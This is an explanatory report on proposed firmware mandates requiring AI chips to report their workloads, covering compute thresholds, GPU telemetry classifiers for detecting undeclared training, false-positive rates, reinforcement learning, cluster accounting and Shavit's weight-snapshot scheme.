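# Firmware reporting mandates for AI chips: what they could detect and why they depend on the manufacturer

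## What firmware is and what a reporting mandate would ask of it

A firmware reporting mandate would legally require AI chips to report what kind of work they are doing, through code built into the chip. The aim is to let a government notice a large AI training run that nobody has declared. So far it is only a proposal. AI governance researchers are interested in it because the rules for the largest AI models depend on figures that developers supply and regulators have no technical means of checking.

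### The chip and the layers around it

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100 and B200 are examples. AI chips are also called accelerators, or GPUs, after the graphics processors they descend from. The manufacturer here means the company that designs and sells the chip and signs its firmware, such as Nvidia, AMD or Huawei, even if a separate factory fabricates it. The operator is whoever owns or runs the machines that contain the chips.

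Several layers lie between the circuits of a chip and the people who use it:

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Does the arithmetic; includes counters and sensors | The manufacturer, until fabrication fixes the design |
| Firmware | Runs on small control processors inside the chip; starts the chip, manages power and clock speed, reads the sensors | The manufacturer |
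| Driver | Runs on the host computer; lets the operating system use the chip | The manufacturer writes it, but the operator installs it and can change it |
| Operating system | Runs the host computer and its programs | The operator, or a customer who rents the machine |
| Data-centre management | Assigns jobs to machines; watches power, cooling and faults | The operator |

An operator who wants to hide something controls all the software in the lower three rows of this table and can make any of it give false readings. Firmware is harder to change. Many chips have secure boot, a start-up check that lets a chip run only firmware signed with the manufacturer's key, so a chip will not load firmware that the operator has edited. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a Future of Life Institute submission to the US Commerce Department, Chaudhry (2024) describes secure boot as an existing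 feature that regulators could build on at fairly low cost. But secure boot also restricts regulators. If a regulator wants a chip to send a new kind of message, it cannot install the code unless the manufacturer signs it.

Much of the data for a report already exists. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty hardware mechanisms, Ansari (2026) notes that the H100 has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. The manufacturer added them for debugging, and software can read them through firmware interfaces. Ansari therefore rates them the cheapest way to meter a chip's work, but also the weakest against an operator who means to cheat.

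### Training, inference and FLOP

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training. A large language model has many billions of them. During training, the chips run text through the network (the forward pass), compare the network's predictions with the text that came next, and work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change (the backward pass). They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, and needs only the forward pass.

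A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication on numbers that can have a fractional part. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives two ways to work out the total. One starts from the model:

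C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter and token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The formula holds for dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights.

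The other way starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is the average share of that peak in use. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer used 370,000 hours of H100 time. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or about 2,300 H100s working for 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as many chip-hours.

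### The thresholds, and who supplies the figures

Governments took an interest in training compute because it is one of the few properties of a model that they can quantify before the model exists. A large run needs thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and its operations can be counted. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that compute matters because the size of a pre-training run, the first and usually largest stage of training, is sometimes a proxy for the risk a model poses. They expect that governments may later have to look at inference and the training that follows pre-training as well.

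The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This brings extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology requires, but it is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The threshold is becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

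The United States set a higher threshold. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require companies to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report their existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had networking of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. A cluster a quarter that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days without its owner having to report the cluster, so the government would have depended on the developer to report the run. The White House rescinded the order in January 2025.

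Both systems rely on what developers report about themselves. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company notifies the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and supplies the information that demonstrates this. The company may estimate its compute by any method, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30% in its own "best judgement". A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that used slightly more than 10^25.

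If a company stays silent, the Commission can still designate its model, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it first has to become aware of the model. Its evaluations also depend on access that the company provides under a 2026 Commission implementing regulation, and testing what a model can do does not establish how many operations went into it. Ansari compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to verify a reported figure or to establish that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

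This may be good enough for a company that intends to comply. Large developers have many employees who would know of a false declaration, and the fines are heavy. This approach is weak against a developer that has decided not to declare or that the fines can't reach.

### What a reporting mandate would add

A mandate would give the regulator a source of information besides company declarations. A developer that uses the hardware formula already takes its utilisation figure from its chips' own readings. Under a mandate, the chips would also send such readings to the regulator or its agent. Chaudhry describes two cross-checks on company declarations. The first is a registry of large groups of chips, which the regulator compares with reports from chip makers, cloud companies and developers. The second is data from the chips themselves.

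*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. One is to verify that declared uses of large-scale computing are what their owners claim. The other is to verify that there are no undeclared uses, which requires accounting for everything that known data centres do and finding hidden ones. Workload reports are most directly relevant to known data centres. They could help with hidden ones only if the regulator also had a list of the chips that should be reporting, so that it could follow up on any that did not.

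Chip reports would be a poor way to audit the exact figure a developer declares, because the legal total includes only some of the operations a chip performs. The Commission's guidelines include the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, even data it later discards. They leave out failed experiments, evaluations of the model, and the repeated calculations that developers use to save memory. A counter on the chip would count all of these the same way. A 20% gap between the chip's count and the declared figure would therefore mean little, but a count several times the declared figure, or a thousand chips that seemed to be training when nobody had declared a run, would be a reason to investigate.

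### Location checks, operating licences and remote shutdown

In public debate, people often confuse reporting with three other measures, partly because all four would rely on the same security features in the chip.

A location check estimates where a chip is. In the common design, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing, such as whether a smuggled chip is running only inference or a chip in the right building is part of an undeclared training run. Scher and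 Thiergart treat locating chips and verifying their use as separate goals, and see the first as groundwork for the second.

An operating licence is a permission the chip needs in order to work, or to work at full speed. Chaudhry suggests licences that lapse, or that the issuer revokes, when a user engages in unapproved or unreported activities. One design in Ansari's survey puts thousands of small security blocks on the chip, each with a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Legal licences are different. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, under which a data-centre operator abroad may need a licence to start supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company. That rule concerns the use of chips, but nothing in the chip enforces it or reports a breach.

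Remote shutdown lets an outside party disable a chip. Ansari also covers a related mechanism, a cap that halts the chip after a set number of operations, without involving an outside party.

Of the four measures, only reporting lets a regulator see what work a chip is doing while leaving the chip running. This matters most when the system makes a mistake, because a false alarm leads to an inquiry instead of shutting down a working data centre. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action. In practice, reporting and enforcement can be hard to separate, since a chip that accepts new firmware to report its work could accept later firmware that limits that work.

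### The parties and the steps of a report

A reporting mandate would involve four parties. The manufacturer writes and signs the firmware. The operator runs the building, the servers and the network. The cloud tenant rents machines from the operator, decides what runs on them, and often controls the operating system and the driver too. The operator may know little about the tenant's work. The regulator, or an agent acting for it, receives the report. One company can fill two of these roles, as when an AI developer owns its data centre. The developer of an undeclared model may be the operator or the tenant, and the two do not always have the same reason to conceal it.

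A report would pass through six steps:

1. Measure. The firmware reads the chip's counters and sensors at intervals.
2. Classify. Some piece of software judges from the readings whether the work looks like training, inference or something else. It could run on the chip, in the data centre or at the regulator, and the choice decides how much raw data leaves the building.
3. Add up. A single H100 at half its peak speed would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the reading from one chip can never show that a run has crossed the threshold. Someone has to establish which chips are working together, and for how long.
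4. Sign. The chip marks the report with a secret signing key, so that the regulator can tell it came from that chip and not from a program imitating it.
5. Send. The report leaves over a network that the operator controls and can disconnect.
6. Check. The regulator verifies the signature, confirms that the chip was running genuine firmware, and compares the totals with what developers have declared.

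The steps depend on one another. A perfect signature is of little use if the signed reading cannot distinguish training from inference, and an accurate classifier is of little use if the operator can alter its inputs.

### Current law

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require AI chips to report their workloads. The technology for a demanding mandate is not ready either. Ansari wrote in April that on-chip metering was among the mechanisms that still needed research and development. The nearest US bill, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of chips. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, 4 December) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has yet to pass. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips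 sent abroad, to keep them out of countries such as China. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits.

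## What a chip's readings reveal about its workload

A workload report starts with what the chip can measure about itself. Nvidia's chips offer nine basic readings, which software on the host computer can request through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML) without noticeably slowing the chip. None of them exposes the model, the data or the code. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well these readings can distinguish training from other workloads.

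### The nine readings

| Reading | What it measures | Typical behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Processor utilisation | Share of the time in which any program is running on the chip | High, with dips while chips exchange results or save the model |
| Memory utilisation | Share of the time in which the chip is reading or writing its memory | Rises and falls with each step |
| Memory used | Amount of memory occupied | Climbs at the start, then stays high and flat |
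| Power | Electricity drawn, in watts | High during computation, low in the pauses |
| Temperature | Heat of the chip | Follows power with a delay |
| Processor clock | Cycles per second of the computing units | Falls when the chip reaches its power or heat limit |
| Memory clock | Cycles per second of the memory | Nearly constant while the chip is busy |
| Traffic in | Data arriving from the host computer | Small, regular deliveries of training data |
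| Traffic out | Data leaving for the host computer | Bursts when the software saves the model |

More detailed counters exist, but collecting them can slow a job down. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method that uses Nvidia's profiling tool to read counters for each small program on the chip. It makes a job take at least 13 times as long, which no operator would accept on a working cluster.

### How training and inference show up

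Training repeats the same step many thousands of times, and the step leaves a pattern in the power readings. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded power ten times a second in 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). The forward pass showed up as a short period of high power. The backward pass lasted longer and its power varied more, because a typical layer needs two large matrix multiplications in the backward pass and only one in the forward pass. After several forward and backward passes, the chip updated the weights. Whenever the software saved a copy of the model, computation mostly stopped and power fell close to its resting level.

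Large runs also pause because their chips compute in near lockstep, stop to exchange results and then start again. An H100's power drops by about 80% within milliseconds when the exchange begins, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a power supply design that absorbs such swings. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the length of one training step at roughly 1 to 10 seconds. A monitor needs at least two readings per cycle to detect the pattern, so one reading a second can follow a ten-second step but not a one-second step. In the faster runs it would record only scattered high and low values.

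Inference also has two phases. A chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which mostly involves rereading the weights from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) puts power draw at 80–90% of the chip's rated power in the prompt phase and 40–60% during generation. On a busy server the two phases overlap because the chip handles many requests at once.

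These phases can produce a regular pattern. When Wang and colleagues kept 32 requests running at all times, the requests tended to finish and restart together, every 2.5 to 26 seconds depending on the model and the chips. That range overlaps with the range for training steps, so a regular pattern alone doesn't identify training. But steady serving lacked the deep, regular drops that come from saving the model.

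Memory use can also help distinguish training a model from running it. Training has to store the weights, the planned change to each weight, and running averages that control the size of the next change. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) puts this at 16 bytes per parameter for a common training method, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Running the same model at the usual precision takes about 2 bytes per parameter, or 16 gigabytes. But serving software often reserves most of the remaining memory as a cache for users' conversations, so memory can be full in either case, and the way it fills is more informative.

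Some training runs may lack the most obvious signal, swings in power use, even when no one is trying to hide the training. Grid operators dislike tens of thousands of chips changing power together, and *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that smooths out these swings in ordinary training.

### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took the nine readings once a second. Of the jobs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering or an idle chip. The training jobs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters, and 421 of them were attempts to disguise training. The jobs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, an average of about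 five minutes each.

Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 30 seconds and calculated 166 statistics for each window. These included the average and spread of each reading, whether power rose and fell at regular intervals, and how memory use changed over time. The classifier was a random forest of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts a window by a series of thresholds and then votes on its label. They divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. All windows from one run stayed in the same group, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had trained on.

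The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of training windows as training (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other windows as training (its false-positive rate). A much simpler linear model reached 89.8% accuracy on the same task, which suggests that the signal lies more in combinations of readings than in any single reading.

The classifier also worked on chip models that were missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and above 99% for the B200. Training on a single model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% between data-centre chips but often fell below 50% when the classifier was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre chip. A regulator would therefore need sample data from a range of chips,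 which is easy to get. For undisguised kinds of job that were missing from the training data, the classifier's average accuracy was 97.6%.

Results were strongest on machines with several GPUs. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests on machines with up to eight data-centre GPUs, the classifier detected 99.6–100% of disguised training, even when it had no examples of that disguise. They attribute this to the regular traffic between chips that share a training job, including traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink, and the traffic readings cover only the connection to the host computer. The classifier must therefore have detected the exchanges indirectly, perhaps through the pauses they cause.

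Detection averaged 92.2% across all the disguises when the classifier had not trained on the one being tested, but fell to between 43 and 87% in the hardest cases. After Rahman and Tajdari added examples of a disguise to the training data, detection of that disguise rose to 100%. A real monitor would need similar regular updates, and its operators would first have to discover each new disguise.

No job in the experiment used more than one machine, while a run of 10^25 FLOP, the kind a mandate would target, needs thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be at least as distinctive because they depend on constant communication, which is plausible but untested. They used only Nvidia chips, and they list serving many users at once among the gaps in their data. This gap matters a great deal because such serving is one of the most common legitimate uses of a data centre. Wang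 and colleagues found that the pattern in which requests arrive changes the power trace more than any other factor, so the 3.06% false-positive rate may not hold for a busy chatbot.

The result also assumes that hardware protects the readings, the channel that carries them and the classifier from tampering, which current chips do not guarantee. Because the operator controls the software that reads NVML, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a chip's supply current with their own probe.

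### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the monitor an advantage. Training on a token takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because of the backward pass. A developer can shift that extra energy use or reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it without giving up the weight updates.

This argument is sound for energy per token, but the monitor measures power, which is energy per second, and none of the nine readings is a token count. A chip training at 650 watts and a chip serving users at 650 watts produce identical power readings, even if the training chip processes a third as many tokens per second.

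The energy used per inference token also varies by much more than a factor of three. Wang and colleagues raised the number of requests a chip handled at once from 1 to 256, using six models on three types of GPU. Average energy per generated token fell about 45-fold, from 3.9 joules to 0.088, because each read of the weights served more requests. Average power rose only from 373 to 573 watts, so power is a poor guide to the energy used per token.

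Inference also does not always draw less power than training. In the same study, H200 chips processing 2,048-token prompts stayed within a few percent of their 700-watt limit. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, expect inference on large fixed batches to run close to a chip's maximum power, and cite an error of about 5% in NVML's power readings, or 35 watts at 700 watts. Rahman and Tajdari point out that inference used less power than training in Microsoft's cloud. That is useful evidence about averages, but it partly reflects fluctuating user demand. An operator with a long queue of documents to process does not have those gaps in demand.

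Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work, mostly inference, on one H100 model. In 101 of them (35%), the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic fell within the range for training. They concluded that a monitor has to look at patterns over time. They propose deploying a two-stage version of their classifier, in which the stage that separates training from inference uses the shape and rhythm of the readings rather than absolute power levels. This makes it less dependent on the particular chip and model.

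The energy argument would be more useful if the regulator also knew how many tokens a cluster had processed. If an operator declared a month of inference with a named model, the regulator could then estimate how much energy that should have taken and ask about any large excess. The estimate would also need the batch sizes and the lengths of prompts and answers, since these can change the energy per token by more than training does.

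### How many flags would be right

An accuracy of 98.2% sounds high enough to act on. Whether it is depends on how rare undeclared training is.

Suppose a regulator sets aside all declared training runs and monitors the remaining 10,000 workloads, of which 100 are undeclared training and 9,900 are inference or other innocent work. If the classifier's error rates for 30-second windows also applied to whole workloads, it would flag about 99 of the 100 training runs and 3.06% of the innocent workloads, or about 303. About one in four of the 402 flags would be correct.

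In general, if p is the share of workloads that are undeclared training, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of flags that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The result is very sensitive to p and f:

| Undeclared training runs among 10,000 | Recall | False-positive rate | Runs caught | Innocent workloads flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
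| 100 | 98.9% | 3.06% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 3.06% | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100, at the lowest detection rate for disguised training | 43% | 3.06% | 43 | 303 | 12% |
| 100 | 98.9% | 0.1% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier flagged were training. This differs from the first row of the table because 62% of their runs were training, compared with 1% in that row.

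A regulator who inspected only flagged workloads would still find one undeclared run in every four inspections, compared with one in every 100 if they inspected at random. The 303 false flags would be a nuisance if each led to a request for an explanation, but they would make the system intolerable if each led to a raid or a shutdown. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) considered similar classifiers run by cloud companies and thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. They suggested asking customers to declare what they are running and following up where the classifier's result is uncertain.

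The classifier gives a probability, so the regulator could also require a higher one before flagging a workload. That would reduce false positives but miss more training runs.

### What repeated sampling changes

A regulator would have many 30-second windows to analyze, since a chip produces 2,880 separate windows a day and a large training run lasts for weeks.

If a single flag is enough to trigger an inquiry, checking more windows puts more innocent jobs under suspicion. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, an innocent job would produce about 88 false flags a day, so nearly every job would be suspected. The regulator would have to require that a certain share of windows look like training. If errors were independent from one window to the next, requiring at least three of five windows to look like training would cut the false-positive rate to about 0.03%, and only about three of the 9,900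 innocent workloads would remain flagged.

The errors are probably not independent. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0% as they varied the window from 15 seconds to two minutes. If temporary noise caused most of the errors, a window eight times as long should have removed many of them. It seems more likely that certain jobs resemble training for as long as they run. An image classifier that processes large batches all day will produce the same misleading readings tomorrow, and more sampling will only make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer. In the worst case, all 303 false flags will remain however long the monitoring continues.

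Longer monitoring helps with jobs that change over time and shows how long an activity lasted. A flag that persists for six weeks is more interesting than one that lasts an afternoon, because few developers need six weeks to train a small model. But monitoring many chips continuously gives rare errors many chances to occur. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran a continuous monitor with an outside sensor and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a GPU. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if one every 8.8 hours were typical, 10,000 chips would set off about 27,000 false alarms a day.

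### What the readings cannot show

Even a correct "training" label leaves out most of what a regulator wants to know. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, the same label covers a small image classifier and a 70-billion-parameter language model. The readings can give some indication of a model's size, but they don't identify the model. Continuing to train somebody else's published model involves the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update as training a new one.

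The readings also reveal nothing about the training data. Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A chip multiplies numbers the same way whether they stand for English words or DNA, so a regulator with only these readings could not have told which threshold applied. A workload's purpose is even harder to determine. Heim and colleagues concluded that a cloud company can't currently verify the model, the data or the code without looking at the customer's confidential material. They thought security features in newer chips might eventually let a customer prove specific facts without disclosing the rest.

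The nine readings also don't include a count of operations. NVML's processor utilisation treats the chip as busy whenever any program is running on it, even if most of its arithmetic units are idle, so it differs from the utilisation in the formula for training compute. Yang and colleagues found that an H100's tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic for neural networks, were active 56% of the time during training but only 10% of the time while the chip generated text. A regulator who multiplied NVML's utilisation by the chip's peak speed could overestimate the FLOP several times over. Nvidia's chips do have a counter for tensor-core activity, which isn't among the nine readings but which a mandate could require.

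### What the readings reveal about customers

Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as preserving privacy, and it does in the sense that the monitor never handles weights, data or prompts. But a company may still regard much of the information the monitor does handle as a trade secret.

*From Servers to Sites* shows, for example, that the power of a server running inference closely follows the number of requests it is handling. Whoever holds the power readings can therefore estimate when a company's customers are active, how fast its traffic is growing and when its service failed. An observer who knew the hardware and the typical length of the answers could also roughly estimate the model's size. Wang and colleagues found that on two H200s, average power rose from 0.91 kilowatts for a model with 8 billion parameters to 1.17 kilowatts for one with 32 billion, while the time between batches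 of finished requests grew from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds.

Heim and colleagues cite research in which a classifier that used technical data from GPU servers could tell ten kinds of model architecture apart with 95% accuracy. They present this as evidence that classification is feasible, but it is also evidence that such data can expose a developer's design choices. This is a serious objection to sending the raw readings to a cloud provider that competes with the developer, and also an objection to sending them to a foreign government.

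One remedy is to classify the work on the chip and report only the result, such as "training, 97% confidence", once an hour. This would hide details of traffic and model size, but the regulator would lack the data needed to check a surprising result or update the classifier when a new kind of work appears. Coarser readings have a similar drawback, because the timing patterns that distinguish training from inference also help expose the customer's business.

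### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. The model attempts a set of tasks, software scores the attempts, and the chips then adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model repeats the process with the next set of tasks. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning after pre-training.

In reinforcement learning for reasoning models, generating the attempts takes about half the training time or more. In their survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured generation at 49% of the time per training step in one setting and 58% in another with longer answers. They also cite other measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. Generation runs on the same software that companies use to serve models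 to customers.

In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that adapted existing models to Cantonese, reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all the other training stages together. Generating text took 81% of the time per reinforcement learning step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one, so it used roughly 70% of the project's GPU time. The share would be lower for a developer that trains a large model from scratch, since pre-training uses so much compute. But a monitor that counted only the windows that look like training would still miss most of the compute used for reinforcement learning.

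How the work appears on each chip depends on how the developer arranges it. Yang and colleagues describe three layouts:

- All the chips alternate between generating and training. In one of their examples, with four chips, generation took 56% of each step, training 39%, and switching between the two 5%.
- Some chips only generate and others only train. The readings of a generating chip then look like inference for the entire run, because inference is what the chip is doing.
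- Every chip does both at once. Yang and colleagues built a system of this kind to make use of arithmetic units that generation leaves idle. On the H100 it raised tensor-core activity from 10% to 51%.

All three are ordinary engineering choices that developers make for speed. Rahman and Tajdari's catalogue of jobs doesn't include reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures don't cover any of them.

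The legal definition of training does not match the physical one either. Attempts generated for reinforcement learning serve a similar purpose to the private synthetic data that the Commission counts, so a chip may well be doing work that counts towards the 10^25 threshold even when a perfectly accurate classifier labels it as inference.

Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary serving in ways that a better classifier might detect. Gholipour and colleagues note that chips often sit idle while the slowest attempts finish, and that the generating software has to load new weights after each update. These events repeat slowly. A typical step in the expensive stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* lasted about 8 minutes for the smaller model and 15 for the larger, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports 15 to 20 minutes for generation alone with a 32-billion-parameter model. A 30-second window is too short to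 contain such a cycle, as are the two-minute windows that Rahman and Tajdari tried. Unlike in the base-rate example, watching for an hour could therefore reveal something new. Even then, one chip's readings would not be enough where generation and training run on separate chips. The monitor would have to find that the generating chips load new weights each time the training chips finish an update.

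## From single chips to a whole training run

A monitor also has to link chips to one another in kinds of training other than reinforcement learning. In any large run, thousands of chips each do a small part of the work, and a chip's readings look much the same whether it is one of 8 or one of 100,000. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a trustworthy report from one chip might not be enough for an auditor to determine whether the activity as a whole breaks a rule. A developer could also report honestly on some of a run's chips and leave out the rest.

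To estimate a training run's size from chip reports, a regulator needs a list of the chips that should be reporting and must know which of them worked together on the same job and for how long.

The grouping is the hardest to obtain because few parts of a data centre have information about the whole cluster. A server's main processor can detect the connections inside that server, and a network switch can detect only the devices plugged into it. The operator's cluster-management software covers the whole cluster, but the operator can alter what it reports. O'Gara and colleagues describe limiting cluster size by having chips check each other's cryptographic identity before they exchange data. The same check could give a regulator a list of each chip's partners. Operators would need to be able to update the list because chips in large clusters regularly fail and need replacing. An operator who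 tampered with a few devices could still use them to connect two clusters that appeared to be separate.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

Once the regulator knows the group and the time, it can use the Commission's hardware formula, which multiplies chips, seconds, peak speed and utilisation.

At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, would take about 29 days. The cluster would perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finish in 2.5 million seconds.

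The regulator can count chips and days, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is the least certain term, and any error in it changes the total by the same proportion. If the regulator assumes 40% and the true figure is 60%, it will estimate 10^26 FLOP for a run of 1.5 × 10^26. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Between 1% and 90%, 100,000 H100s working for 29 days could have performed anything from 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.25 × 10^26 FLOP, which runs from well under the EU threshold to more than twice the old American one.

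Even a perfect counter would count more than the legal total, which excludes calculations that developers repeat to save memory. A chip that redoes the whole forward pass during the backward pass performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so its counter would read a third higher than a correct declaration.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

The same arithmetic can help an operator show that it has not carried out an undeclared run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method, known as compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the entries, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) extends the method to companies that do no AI work. They could add up signed receipts for their simulations to show that their chips did nothing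 else that month.

A verifier has to account for nearly all of a cluster's chip-hours to rule out a hidden training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million of them (8%), but a run of 10^25 takes only 6.9 million (0.8%). A verifier who can account for 95% of the hours can therefore rule out the larger run but not the smaller one.

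Baker and colleagues would convert declared work into chip-hours by dividing the declared operations by the chip's peak speed and by the best utilisation the work could plausibly reach. They would set that utilisation high because a low figure would let an operator attribute too many hours to declared work and use the excess for undeclared work. This would disadvantage honest operators whose utilisation was lower. If an operator declares a run of 10^26 FLOP that took 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but the verifier thinks 50% was achievable, the verifier will accept only about 56 million hours. The other 14 million or so would be enough for a second run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the operator would have to explain them. Operators could also pad the register, for instance by declaring the same job more times than they ran it, so the verifier would have to look for near-duplicates.

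### Shavit's proposal

Much of the thinking about firmware and training runs goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Shavit's scheme uses the contents of one chip's memory, rather than the chip's own count of operations, as evidence of the training run it took part in.

1. Governments track each AI chip from the factory to its final owner and enter it in a directory. Shavit thought this feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips.
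2. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change at all, and keeps it where the operator can't alter it. The timing has to be random, since an operator who knew it could swap in false weights beforehand.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the weights from along the way.
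4. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips from the directory. For each one they check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can visit the data centre, or the operator can send the chips to a neutral site.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce the training record that led to those weights. The inspectors rerun a few segments of the training on a computer cluster that both sides trust, and check that they get roughly the same weights. The developer's data and model never leave that cluster.

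One chip can lead inspectors to a whole training run because the model weights on it depend on everything that happened earlier in the run, on every chip. The developer can't easily explain those weights without revealing how much computing the run used and what data went into it. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

Several parts of the scheme were unsolved in 2023. The firmware has to find the weights, which different training programs store in different places. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw no straightforward way for the firmware to tell this apart from training. Some chips would have to be exempt until there was a way to do so. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a step towards one, though it did less well on disguises that were not in its training data.

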